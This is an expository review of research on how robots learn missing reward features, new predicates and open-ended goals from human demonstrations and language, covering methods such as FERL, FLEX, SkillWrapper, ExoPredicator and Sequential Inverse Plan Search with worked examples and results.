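The person has to know what the robot is missing and be able to show it. Distance from a laptop is easy to show, but slowing down near fragile objects is harder, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Hard limits are also difficult to demonstrate, because the value jumps from "fine" to "forbidden" and the person cannot lower it gradually. FERL's features depend on a single state, so no trace could teach a robot to pass a trolley on the same side as it passed the table, unless the state recorded the earlier choice.

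The feature must also be computable from the robot's raw state. FERL can learn closeness to the laptop because the laptop's coordinates are among the network's inputs. If the robot had not detected the laptop as an object, the network could at best learn to avoid a place on the counter. If the raw state contains only positions and orientations, traces won't help the network learn about dirt or a wet floor.

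Even when the right information is available, the network may rely on something else that is correlated with it. Suppose the person always moves the robot's hand away from the laptop and downwards. Height then falls along every trace, just as closeness does, so a network that measures height puts all the pairs in the right order. Traces at a constant height would reveal the mistake. Similarly, if the laptop never moves, the network may learn closeness to that spot instead of closeness to the laptop.

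Bobu and colleagues found that networks trained on a full description of the arm and the objects often picked up accidental patterns. That description has 97 numbers, many of them redundant. They cut it to 36, but the problem still affected the features for the person and the movable laptop. When they trained the feature for two objects on only the nine coordinates it depends on, the network also learned its finer details.

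They also had the robot choose its own inputs. It used half the traces to train one network on positions and another on orientations, then kept the one that did better on the other half. It chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the learned feature was worse when it chose wrongly.

Before using a new feature, the robot could check whether the feature explains the original push, or show the person what it has learned. The first check would not catch a robot that had learned "close to this spot", because that explains the push as well as the intended feature does. The person might notice the mistake if the robot showed her what it would do if the laptop were somewhere else.

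### Letting the robot propose the feature

If the person can't say what is missing, the robot could guess. Stuart Armstrong sketched how this might work in *Goal completion*, an earlier proposal with a worked example but no experiment. The agent knows part of the goal, watches an expert and looks for a feature that would explain the rest.

In his example, a rocket has to travel 36 squares to a space station and stop there. Each turn, it can change its speed by up to 2. The agent knows that it loses 1 point for every turn before docking. It doesn't know that it loses 10 points for changing speed by 2, which makes the passengers uncomfortable. The expert changes speed by only 1 at a time and docks after 12 turns, but the best plan the agent can find for the goal it knows takes 9 turns.

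An agent using IRL tries to match the expert's feature totals, and here it can match them while behaving nothing like the expert. It can toss a weighted coin at the start, then either dock in 9 turns or never dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 73% chance of docking gives exactly the expert's expected totals for the two features the agent knows, time and docking. Watching the expert start from other positions doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has no feature for what the expert is avoiding.

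Armstrong's agent therefore looks for a new feature that distinguishes the expert's actions from its own. It could always invent one that records every difference between them, but that would be useless in a new situation, so it needs a fairly short list of plausible candidates or a prior over them. In this example, the feature "changes speed by 2 in either direction" solves the problem at once. If the agent tries "speeds up by 2" first, it will stop speeding up sharply but continue to brake sharply, and will have to add a second feature for braking. Armstrong suggests that the agent could also ask people whether a candidate makes sense before adding it.

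In FERL, the person supplies the missing feature through her traces. The robot using Armstrong's method can find only features that its list or prior allows for, so its results depend heavily on where those candidates come from.

### Candidates from language models

Language models can suggest candidate features because they were trained on a lot of text about what people care about. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) uses one to select the parts of a state that matter for a described task. Each feature of the state needs a label in words, so the method chooses from features that the robot already has. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) handles preferences that the description leaves out. When two demonstrations of the same task differ for no stated reason, it prompts a language model for a preference that might explain the difference.

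*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ALGAE, which alternates between two steps. A language model proposes a feature that might explain the demonstrations, then IRL estimates its weight. This is close to Armstrong's procedure, with the language model in place of the list. Peng and colleagues report that ALGAE can detect and define a missing feature with no human input beyond the demonstrations.

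Other methods use language or images to learn the reward more directly. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains a single reward model that takes a person's words as an input to adapt to different preferences. *Vision-language models*, which process both pictures and text, can also compare outcomes in place of a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri and Kawada, 2026) trains a reward on such a model's rankings of several outcomes at once. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses comparisons that the model can probably judge, because the model often gives no answer when the images are hard to tell apart. Robots trained this way succeeded on average in 88.9% of attempts at benchmark tasks, 23.3 percentage points more than the baselines. But when a model makes the comparisons, the reward reflects one person's wish about her laptop only if somebody tells the model about it.

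Human comparisons can set the weight of a feature once the robot has it. Merker and colleagues' question-asking method starts from a set of candidate features, which may be handmade, learned from people or extracted from a language model.

### Adding, widening and removing features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses a language model to edit the robot's feature set in three steps. It starts from what a person says when the robot gets something wrong. For example, the person might say, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

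1. *Add.* The model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it names a new one, distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
2. *Generalise.* The model guesses the broader intention, which is to protect electronics, and rewrites the feature to include phones and other devices.
3. *Mask.* The model goes through the features one by one and removes any that look irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

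The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The second step can generalize too broadly, as can the move from two particular mugs to every dirty mug. For example, the person may not mind coffee near an old calculator.

The researchers tested FLEX with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on a simulated robot crossing a small grid. The table shows average scores from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best), with a column for each kind of edit that the feature set needed.

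| Method | Add only | Generalise only | Mask only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE, which only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list of features, then masking | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request for a whole new feature set | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed these tests around FLEX's three operations, so methods with only one of them predictably did worse. The last row is a more informative comparison because that method used the same language model without the separate steps or any restriction on what it could change. In a simulated arm task with five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

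Twelve people then typed their own corrections to a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on doing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended effects. As in the FERL study, the researchers chose the preference beforehand. This time they also showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

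Explaining a feature in words is quicker than recording ten traces, and it can convey why the laptop matters, which a trace can't. But "don't spill coffee on my laptop" doesn't specify how far away the robot should stay, which a trace shows by ending where the person feels comfortable. FLEX also doesn't use what a correction reveals about weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't directly change the penalty for closeness. The model's code needs data, such as the text descriptions attached to objects that FLEX relies on to recognise a phone as electronic.

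FLEX guesses best when people want what most others want. The researchers acknowledge that it fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Someone who likes her coffee right beside the laptop while she types might find it easier to show the robot what she wants by moving its arm.

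## How can a robot add new kinds of object and new predicates?

A goal such as "every dirty mug is in the sink" needs predicates such as mug(x) and dirty(x), not just numerical features like closeness to a laptop. A robot that lacks these predicates has to learn to recognise mugs and dirt. If it plans in logic, it also has to learn which actions make a mug dirty or clean.

Two early systems learned new kinds of object or new predicates from people who were showing or telling the robot what to do. In much of the recent work, the robot learns them to predict the effects of its actions, which is a different problem.

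### Concepts from tidying a table

In *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz taught a humanoid robot called Simon to tidy a table. Simon started with seven measurements of each object: its position relative to the robot, its position relative to a small shelf, height, width, area, number of corners and mix of colours. It had no terms for "green", "tea bag" or "on the shelf".

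In each demonstration, a person moved one object, and Simon compared the table before and after. Simon treated the new values of any properties that had changed as candidates for the goal, and the object's initial values as candidate conditions for choosing it. If people kept moving green tea bags to the right side of the table, the goal would concern position, and the conditions would include a squarish outline and a narrow range of colours.

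Several demonstrations gave a cluster of values for each measurement. Simon used principal components analysis to find the mean of the cluster and the directions in which the values varied. It then drew a boundary 2.5 standard deviations from the mean in each direction. Anything inside the boundary counted as an instance of a new concept, and values nearer the mean were more typical instances. This is unsupervised learning, because nobody told Simon which concepts to form. For example, it formed a concept that matched "on the shelf" from the places where people had put the markers.

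When somebody taught Simon another task, it used Bayes' rule to decide which of its concepts applied. The likelihood of a concept was the fraction of demonstrations it fitted, and the prior favoured narrow concepts over broad ones. A concept that fitted every demonstration replaced the raw measurement it came from. If none did, Simon went back to the raw measurement and formed a new concept. For example, a robot that knows "red" would have to form a new concept for a task about orange objects.

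Five people who were not robotics experts each gave eight demonstrations of five tasks. Simon formed its concepts from the first two tasks, putting markers on the shelf and moving green tea bags to the right, and reused them in the other three. The goals it learned with these concepts fitted 86%, 77% and 75% of the demonstrations, compared with 84%, 75% and 73% when it used only raw measurements. The concepts mainly helped Simon learn faster. In the last task, moving objects from the shelf to the left side of the table, learning from raw measurements caught up only after about 17 demonstrations. Chao and colleagues explain that a robot needs at least four points to outline a shelf but only one to recognise a shelf it already knows.

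Simon accidentally learned the concept "left side of the table", which it needed for the last task, because people showing it how to move tea bags to the right picked ones that started on the left. It learned "anywhere on the table" and "any colour" in the same way, and these match almost everything. Such broad concepts could not lower the test score, which measured only how many of the demonstrations a goal fitted, so a goal that accepted every object and position would have scored 100%.

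Simon built its concepts only from the objects that people moved, and this weakness would matter in the kitchen too. If a person takes the dirty mugs to the sink and leaves the clean ones on the counter, the clean ones are good evidence that she is choosing by dirt, but Simon would not use them. It could form a concept of dirt only if stains showed up in its colour measurement, and even then the concept might well include clean mugs.

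### An unknown word for an unknown object

In *Learning Unknown Groundings for Natural Language Interaction with Mobile Robots*, Tucker, Aksaray and colleagues (2019) built a robot that can obey "move towards the cone" even if the word "cone" isn't in its vocabulary and it has no classifier for cones. The robot treats an unfamiliar noun as probably referring to an unfamiliar object.

1. The robot finds the objects in its camera image and runs a classifier for every type it knows. If no classifier is confident enough, it labels the object as unknown.
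2. It checks the nouns in the command against a list of words it has met before.
3. A probabilistic model scores each pairing of a phrase with an object. The model has learned from examples that unknown nouns tend to go with unknown objects, and it can use a word like "green" to choose between several of them.
4. If the robot sees no unknown object, it assumes that one may be out of view and turns to look for it.
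5. Once it has linked the word to an object, it collects pictures, trains a classifier for the new type, adds the word to its list and retrains the model.

The simulated tests used eight types of object, and online workers wrote the commands. The robot already knew cubes, spheres and cylinders, and had to learn traffic cones, fire hydrants, mailboxes, door handles and power drills as they came up. It received ten commands in each of 30 trials. It learned at least three of the five new types in every trial and all five in 10% of trials. Between 70% and 90% of commands led it to the right object, depending on how far into the trial they came. By the tenth command, about half of its correct answers involved types it had learned during the trial.

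Tucker and colleagues gave 100 other commands to an older model that had no category for unknown objects. It interpreted 30 of the 35 commands with familiar nouns correctly and none of the 65 with unfamiliar ones. In 17 of those 65 cases it chose a wrong object, and in the rest no answer had a high enough confidence score to use. It made the same mistake as a goal learner with a closed list, because it could only choose among objects it had names for.

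They also demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot. It had a category for jars but not for boxes, and when told to "move to the box", it drove to the only object it couldn't classify. When told to "move to the fruits" while everything in view was familiar, it turned until it saw something unfamiliar. The demonstration used only a handful of commands, so it gives no success rate.

The robot's mistakes mostly came from scenes with several unknown objects that the wording didn't distinguish. Such a mistake can last, because the robot retrains on its first guess and has no way to withdraw it. The wheeled robot also added each object it recognised to its training pictures, so a wrong label could make it more likely to repeat the error.

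This method could teach a robot "mug" but not "dirty". Tucker and colleagues restrict unknown words to nouns for types of object. The classifiers would recognise a dirty mug as a mug, so the robot would not detect an unfamiliar object. Learning a property requires comparing objects of the same type.

### How predicate invention works

*Predicate invention* means finding new predicates that help a robot plan. Suppose the coffee machine in the kitchen rejects stained mugs, but the robot doesn't know why. The robot has put eight mugs in the machine, which accepted five and rejected three. The robot's existing predicates describe all eight attempts identically.

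The robot first proposes candidate predicates, either by combining simpler terms or by asking a language model to suggest them from a record of what happened. It then makes each candidate testable, for example by writing a short program, training a neural network or asking a vision-language model about a picture. Next, it scores the candidates by how well they explain what happened. For simplicity, suppose the robot predicts that the machine will refuse a mug whenever the candidate is true.

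| Candidate | True of the 3 refused mugs | True of the 5 accepted mugs | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty(x) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| blue(x) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| hasHandle(x) | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Without a new predicate, the robot predicts that the machine will accept every mug and is wrong three times. If the robot counts 1 point for each new predicate and 1 point for each wrong prediction, the total is 3 with no new predicate, 1 with dirty(x), 3 with blue(x) and 2 with both. The robot chooses the lowest total, so it adds dirty(x) and stops.

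Finally, the robot updates its planning model. Making coffee now has the *precondition* that the mug isn't dirty. If dirty(x) was true before each wash and false afterwards, washing has the *effect* of making it false. The robot can now plan to wash a dirty mug before making coffee, even if nobody has shown it that sequence.

### Invention from demonstrations

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to tasks in which the world also changes by itself, as when water heats up in a kettle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generates concepts from one or two demonstrations and writes a short Python function for each. Because 20 candidates would give more than a million possible sets, the search starts with no predicates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score. A set scores better if it makes the observed changes more probable with fewer predicates and simpler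 rules. In practice, the score also depends on whether a planner using that set can find plans like the successful demonstrations without much searching.

The robot also has to learn what causes each change that its own actions don't explain. For each one, the program collects the facts that were true every time before it happened. Gemini suggests a few plausible sets of causes, and the program chooses between them using a Bayesian score. Without Gemini's suggestions, the program would sometimes have had to check as many as 2⁵⁰ possible sets.

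Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings. After training on one or two tasks in each, it solved nearly all of 50 new tasks in three settings and more than 80% in the other two, although the new tasks had more objects and harder goals. A version that learned nothing solved almost none. The method did at least as well as hand-written predicates in four settings, and better in two of those. Liang and colleagues attribute the better results to the time delays the method learned from data, so these results don't show that the invented predicates were better than the hand-written ones.

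A robot can invent the right predicate but learn an incomplete rule about it. In a task about boiling water, the robot invented a predicate for whether water was spilling. It learned that water spills if the tap runs with no jug underneath, but not that it also spills when the jug is full, because the method looks for only one cause of each change that happens by itself. A kitchen robot could similarly learn that mugs get dirty from coffee but miss that they also get dirty from dust.

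Liang and colleagues simplified perception by giving the robot every object feature that a useful predicate might need. The robot could define dirty(x) as "stain level above 0.1" only if someone had already supplied stain level as a feature. Defining this predicate would extend the ontology of a planner that can use only predicates, but not that of a robot that can already state goals with numerical thresholds.

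### Starting without any predicates

The robot in *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates and no stain levels. It has a set of skills, such as picking up or stacking, and can see whether each attempt succeeded. It doesn't know in advance when a skill will work or what it will change.

The robot practises its skills to find out what its predicates miss. A language model proposes sequences of skills, and the robot favours those that are likely to produce a good mix of successes and failures and that use skills in unfamiliar orders. It then looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill that it cannot distinguish using its predicates. The two attempts may appear to start from the same situation or to have the same effect.

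The robot then shows the pair of attempts to GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and asks for a predicate that separates them. In the kitchen, the pair might show one mug that the machine accepted and one that it rejected, and GPT-5 might suggest "dirty". The robot also uses GPT-5 as the classifier, asking it whether the predicate is true in a given picture. The robot keeps the predicate only if doing so helps explain the attempts recorded so far, which reduces the damage from an occasional wrong answer.

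Yang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. They wrote 20 easy problems that take up to seven steps, 20 hard ones that take up to 15, and ten that the robot should recognise as impossible. The table shows average results.

| Method | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and actions written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
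| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without its rules for choosing practice | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| The simulator's own predicates, with no invention | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| A model that chooses each action from a picture | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| Predicates invented in bulk from all the pictures | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random practice | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The most informative comparison is between two ways of asking the same model for predicates. Asking it to explain a specific contrast worked far better than showing it everything and asking for useful predicates in bulk. The rules for choosing practice made no clear difference on easy problems but helped on hard ones, though results there varied a lot between runs without the rules. The perfect score for random practice on impossible problems means little, because that version found hardly any plans.

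In a test with a real robot arm, SkillWrapper solved 77% of problems in the small settings where it had practised, compared with 67% for the expert's model, but the test included only five such problems and three runs. It recognised only 67% of impossible problems, compared with all of them in the simulated kitchen.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if the robot resolves every contrasting pair in its data, its model will be consistent with every success and failure it has seen. With more practice, the model's average error will approach zero, provided that GPT-5 always judges the predicates correctly and the model comes from a fixed, finite set. A fully correct model is *sound*, meaning its plans work as predicted, and *complete*, meaning it contains a plan whenever the robot's skills allow one. The proof of soundness does not cover plans in which the model predicts two different effects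 for the same action.

These guarantees concern the robot's skills. If every skill works equally well on clean and dirty mugs, a model with no predicate for dirt can still be completely correct, but it won't distinguish the mugs the person wants in the sink from the rest.

### Guesses about effects

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) presents UniPred, a method that combines a language model's rough predictions with training on demonstrations. UniPred prompts the language model to predict how each action changes a possible predicate. For a predicate meaning "dirty", it might predict that washing a mug makes the predicate false and that picking the mug up doesn't change it. These predictions provide approximate labels, so a neural network can learn the predicate from pictures taken before and after washing without anyone marking which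 mugs are dirty. If the network can't fit the labels, UniPred feeds this result back to the language model, which revises its prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested UniPred on five simulated and two real tasks. They report that it succeeded two to four times as often as methods that relied on a language model alone, and learned three to four times faster than methods that used only data.

UniPred can also build predicates with words like "all" and "no". In one task, the robot has to put every toy in a box before wiping the table, so it can wipe only when no toys are left on the table, however many there were. The goal "no dirty mug outside the sink" has the same form. ExoPredicator would have more difficulty with this goal because its rules are lists of facts about particular objects and its prompt rules out predicates built from other predicates.

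### Who supplies the goal?

In the coffee machine example, the robot kept dirty(x) because it explained three refusals. If the machine had accepted all eight mugs, dirty(x) would have carried a 1-point penalty and explained nothing. The robot would have discarded it, even if a language model had suggested it and the person cared only about whether mugs were dirty.

In ExoPredicator, the designers supply the goal predicates. Gemini proposes new predicates, and its prompt specifies which predicate the robot is trying to make true. The table gives examples of what the designers supplied and what the robot invented.

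| Task | Goal predicate supplied | Predicates invented |
|---|---|---|
| Fill cups with coffee | CupFilled | JugFilled |
| Water plants, using a jug that matches the pot | Grown | ColorMatches |
| Boil water without spilling any | HumanHappy | JugIsFull, JugIsHot, NotSpilling |
| Topple dominoes | Toppled | NOT-IsImmovable |
| Blow a ball through a maze with fans | BallAtLoc | FanFaces |

The invented predicates mostly describe what has to happen before the robot can reach its goal. For example, a robot that knows it must fill the cups discovers that it helps to fill the jug first. The robot now has more concepts to plan with, but it hasn't inferred what anybody wants.

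The robot comes closest to learning a person's goal in the boiling task. The designers gave it a predicate called HumanHappy but not the rule for when the predicate is true. From demonstrations, the robot learned that the person becomes happy when the jug is full and hot, nothing is spilling, the tap and burner are off, and the robot's hand is empty. The last condition may be an accident, because the robot needs an empty hand to switch off the burner and its hand is always empty just afterwards.

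If a real person's reactions determined when HumanHappy was true, a robot could learn something about her wishes in this way. It would have a reason to keep dirty(x), because dirt would help predict when she was satisfied. But in the experiments, the simulator supplied HumanHappy's value, which was always available and correct. A real person may say nothing when she is satisfied, or be pleased about something unrelated to the mugs.

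SkillWrapper needs no goal predicate, but someone has to give it a desired final state as the goal for each problem. From a picture of mugs 2 and 5 in the sink, it would get only the goal "mug 2 and mug 5 in the sink", so someone would have to provide a new picture whenever other mugs were dirty.

UniPred receives the goal predicates too, along with all *static* predicates, which never change during a task. Wang and colleagues' examples include whether a toy is red or small. UniPred invents only *dynamic* predicates, which can change. If the kitchen robot can wash mugs, "dirty" is a dynamic predicate that UniPred might discover. But if the robot only carries mugs to the sink and the person washes them later, "dirty" never changes while the robot is working, so the designers would have to supply it as a static predicate.

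### Learning the goal's predicates from people

Chao and colleagues' older system got both its concepts and its goals from people. Their robot, Simon, formed the concept "on the shelf" because people kept putting things there, whether or not being on the shelf affected any of Simon's actions. But its concepts were only ranges of values for seven measurements.

People can also explain a predicate in words. InterPreT (Han et al., 2024) learns predicates from language feedback. Yang and colleagues say it starts with no predicates but depends on human guidance, and they consider its need for extensive feedback a drawback. That feedback may be an advantage for learning goals, however, because a person can tell the robot that a mug is dirty even if dirt doesn't affect any of the robot's skills. A robot that practises alone would have no reason to notice the dirt.

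SkillWrapper's search for contrasting pairs could perhaps be adapted to a person's choices. Suppose two mugs are the same according to every predicate the robot has, but the person takes one to the sink and leaves the other on the counter. The robot could show both to a vision-language model and ask how they differ. This would use the clean mugs that Simon's method ignores. One pair would be weak evidence, because the person may have taken the nearer mug or stopped when the phone rang. The robot would therefore need to check any suggestion against her choices on other days. None of ExoPredicator, SkillWrapper and UniPred includes such a test.

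A person's choices can also be less consistent evidence than failed skills. A coffee machine that rejects stained mugs will probably reject them every time, but a person may leave a dirty mug because she is still drinking from it. A robot might invent a predicate to explain each such exception unless its model of her allowed for noise.

### What a new symbol needs

A robot can't use a new predicate such as "dirty" until it has a classifier that detects whether an object is dirty and a description of which actions change that. Planners normally treat a fact as unchanged by an action unless the action's description mentions it. If the description of washing doesn't mention dirt, the planner will predict that a washed mug is as dirty as before, and it will find no way to produce a clean one.

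The robot must also consider goals that use the new predicate. A robot could recognise dirt perfectly and know that washing removes it, but if it considered only goals about where objects stand, a person's goal of cleaning something would be outside its hypothesis space. Tucker and colleagues' robot avoids this problem for new object types because its commands already have a place for a noun. Once it has learned "cone", it can use the word in every kind of command it understands.

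Large systems may store a predicate in several places that have to agree. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a single vocabulary for its ontology and its planner. Each class in the ontology is also an object type in the PDDL planning domain, and each property is a predicate with the same name. Language-model agents look up the relevant objects and write the goal in this vocabulary, and a conventional planner finds the actions.

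This arrangement works well when the vocabulary is sufficient. On 150 household tasks, OntoPlan succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 27% and 13% for two earlier systems that used the same language model and the same 16 basic actions. Nam and colleagues ran these tests on symbolic descriptions of five buildings that already recorded every object and its state, so they used no camera or classifier.

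The same classes and properties covered all the buildings, which contained between 50 and 1,269 objects. Adding another mug to such a system means adding facts about that mug. Adding a new property takes more work, because somebody has to change both the ontology and the planner to keep a one-to-one match between them. For dirty(x), that person would have to define the property in the ontology, add the predicate to the planning domain, rewrite the effects of washing and supply the facts about each mug.

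Anyone adding a property would also need to check how it interacts with existing rules. A reasoning program uses the rules in OntoPlan's ontology to derive further facts, for example that an object the robot carries is in the same room as the robot. In one building, the program expanded 2,908 recorded facts to 19,394. A new rule that anything standing in dirty water is dirty would apply at once to every object in the sink, including the clean spoons.

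If someone updates only the ontology, the robot may be able to find the dirty mugs, but the planner will reject any goal that mentions dirt. Updating only the planning domain can cause a less obvious failure. PDDL planners normally treat unlisted facts as false. If no facts about dirt are listed, every mug counts as clean, so the goal "every dirty mug is in the sink" is already true. The planner then returns an empty plan and reports success while the dirty mugs are still on the counter.

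## How can a robot infer a goal that nobody listed in advance?

Even a robot with every concept it needs may never consider the goal "dirty mugs in the sink and clean ones on the shelf", which is one of thousands it could express. To check each goal against the person's actions, the robot would have to work out how someone would reach that goal. People don't seem to check every possibility this way. When a friend walks to the kitchen, we think of a snack or a cup of tea, and thousands of other goals never occur to us.

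A robot can generate a few plausible goals, check them against what the person does, and replace the ones that fit badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a method like this from a particle filter and a model of how people plan.

### Particle filters

A particle filter represents uncertainty with a sample of guesses, called particles, each with a weight. Robots often use one to work out where they are in a building. A robot starts with hundreds of guesses about its position. When it drives forward a metre, it moves every guess forward a metre. When it detects a door, it raises the weights of guesses next to a door on its map and lowers the rest.

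*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) calls these two steps propagating and weighting, and adds a third, *resampling*. Resampling is needed because the weights soon become very uneven. In an example with five particles from *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019), one particle holds nearly all the weight after six steps, so the other four are wasted. To resample, the filter draws a new set of particles from the old set, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It usually copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones.

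If each particle in a particle filter is a guess about a person's goal, and her goal doesn't change, the propagation step leaves every guess as it was. Resampling can only copy or drop guesses, so a filter that starts with 50 goals will never contain a 51st unless something else adds it.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared Bayesian IRL with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a particle filter that infers which goal on a list an agent is pursuing. Each particle holds a goal and part of a plan for reaching it. In the 2020 version of Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five listed words, and SIPS starts with ten particles for each word.

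SIPS deliberately keeps the plans short. For each particle, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of states the agent examines before acting. The average budget is 38 states. SIPS then searches from the current state towards the particle's goal, mostly following promising moves but sometimes a worse one, until the budget runs out. The particle's plan is the route found by then, even if it doesn't reach the goal.

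SIPS then compares each plan with what the agent does and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observation. Because SIPS allows for sensor errors, a mismatch lowers the weight without making it zero. SIPS plans again only when a particle's plan runs out, which saves a lot of computation.

When a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS resamples. It can then *rejuvenate* the sample by changing some of the particles. For example, it can swap a particle's goal for another that looks close to the current state. The new goal still has to come from the list, but it can be one that SIPS dropped earlier. SIPS can also redo a plan from around the point where the plan stopped matching the agent's actions. It needed rejuvenation to explain the actions of agents who backtracked or got stuck, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found rejuvenation hard to tune and left it out of their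 main accuracy tests.

### Proposing goals from subgoals

The open-ended version of SIPS (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a *proposer*, a program that suggests goals based on what the agent has done so far. The proposer uses information about which subgoals tend to go together. Someone who has boiled a kettle will often make tea next. A person who has put two dirty mugs in the sink and a clean one on the shelf has achieved parts of a larger goal, and a robot could guess the rest.

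In Block Words, the subgoals are partial words. The proposer first tries to complete the tower the agent has just added to, using statistics about which letters go together in English. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the agent may have been moving a block to reach one underneath, so the proposer looks for a word that uses one of the blocks that were underneath. If that fails too, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words, and completes it.

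After each action, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It draws N new goals from the proposer.
2. For each new goal, it simulates how somebody with that goal would have planned from the beginning.
3. It gives each new goal the weight P(g) × P(actions so far | g) / Q(g), where Q(g) is the probability that the proposer suggests g.
4. It multiplies the weight of each older goal by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
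5. It resamples the old and new goals together, keeping N.
6. It merges duplicates and adds up their weights.

The algorithm computes the likelihood with the noisily rational model, using a short search to estimate how much effort it would take to reach the goal after each possible action. It can therefore judge a new goal by actions taken before that goal was proposed. A word proposed at the tenth step gains nothing from fitting the latest move if it makes the first nine implausible.

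### Why the algorithm divides by Q

Without the division, how often the proposer suggests a goal would count as evidence about the agent. The proposer in Block Words learned from word frequencies, so it suggests common words more often, and the prior favours them too. A word twice as common as another would have twice the prior and be suggested about twice as often, so it would get about four times the weight.

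Dividing by Q(g) cancels this effect. On average, each draw from the proposer contributes the following weight to goal g:

Q(g) × P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g) = P(g) × P(actions | g)

The right-hand side is what Bayes' rule requires, and Q has disappeared from it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an agent who puts an "i" on top of a tower that reads "nk". The tower now reads "ink", which suggests "pink". Then the agent puts a "t" on the "p". The tower could still become "pink", but someone who wanted to spell it would now have to take the "t" off first.

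Suppose the "t" had been on an "l", so that someone spelling "link" had to move it anyway. In this invented example, the proposer suggests "pink" 80% of the time and "link" 20%. The two words are equally common, and putting the "i" on the "n" was equally sensible for both, so we can set P(g) × P(actions | g) to 1 for each.

| | "pink" | "link" |
|---|---|---|
| Copies among ten proposals | 8 | 2 |
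| Weight of each copy | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Total weight | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the weight | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of putting the "t" on the "p" | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Total weight afterwards | 0.1 | 2 |
| Share afterwards | 5% | 95% |

Without the division, "pink" would have started with 80% of the weight and still had 17% after the second move. With the division, a filter that resampled these particles down to two would lose "pink" about 91% of the time. It would then merge the two copies of "link" so that it plans for that word only once. The proposer may well suggest "pink" again, because the tower still spells "ink", but the new copy will get a low weight because of the "t".

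The algorithm can't calculate Q(g) exactly, because the proposer picks a tower at random before it completes a word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead divide by the probability of the word given the tower that the proposer picked. They state that this gives the right correction on average, but that is true only if the proposer could have reached the word from every tower it might have picked. Suppose it picks "ink" half the time and "sta" the other half. It can reach "pink" only from "ink", so "pink" gets only half the weight it should. The proposer's preference for some towers can therefore still affect the result.

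### Guessing words with 100 people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with 100 people in 16 Block Words scenarios, with each person watching eight. The animation paused at several points so that participants could enter any number of guesses at the word and remove any they no longer believed. They knew only that the word had three to eight letters and that the blocks could spell it. A correct guess earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by the number of guesses on their list, so longer lists earned less.

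The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three models. The first was open-ended SIPS with 2 to 50 samples. The second, exact inference, used the same model of the agent but covered every English word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scenario). The third used the proposer alone, without checking whether its suggestions fitted the actions.

The measure of similarity was *intersection over union*, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no word in common. For example, if people split evenly between "take" and "make" while a model assigns "take" a probability of 1, the score is 0.33.

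| Compared with people's average guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| One half of the participants with the other half | 0.44 |

SIPS matched people best, but not by much. The researchers chose the models' settings to maximise the overlap, so these figures may somewhat overstate the match. They excluded 175 of the 800 responses because participants never updated their guesses or only added to them.

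The differences between the models are clearer in individual scenarios. In one, the agent put an "m" on an "f" at the tenth step, which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People, SIPS and exact inference all accounted for this, but the proposer alone did not. In the four scenarios where some obvious completions made no sense given the agent's moves, people and SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposer. People therefore seem to check their guesses against the agent's actions.

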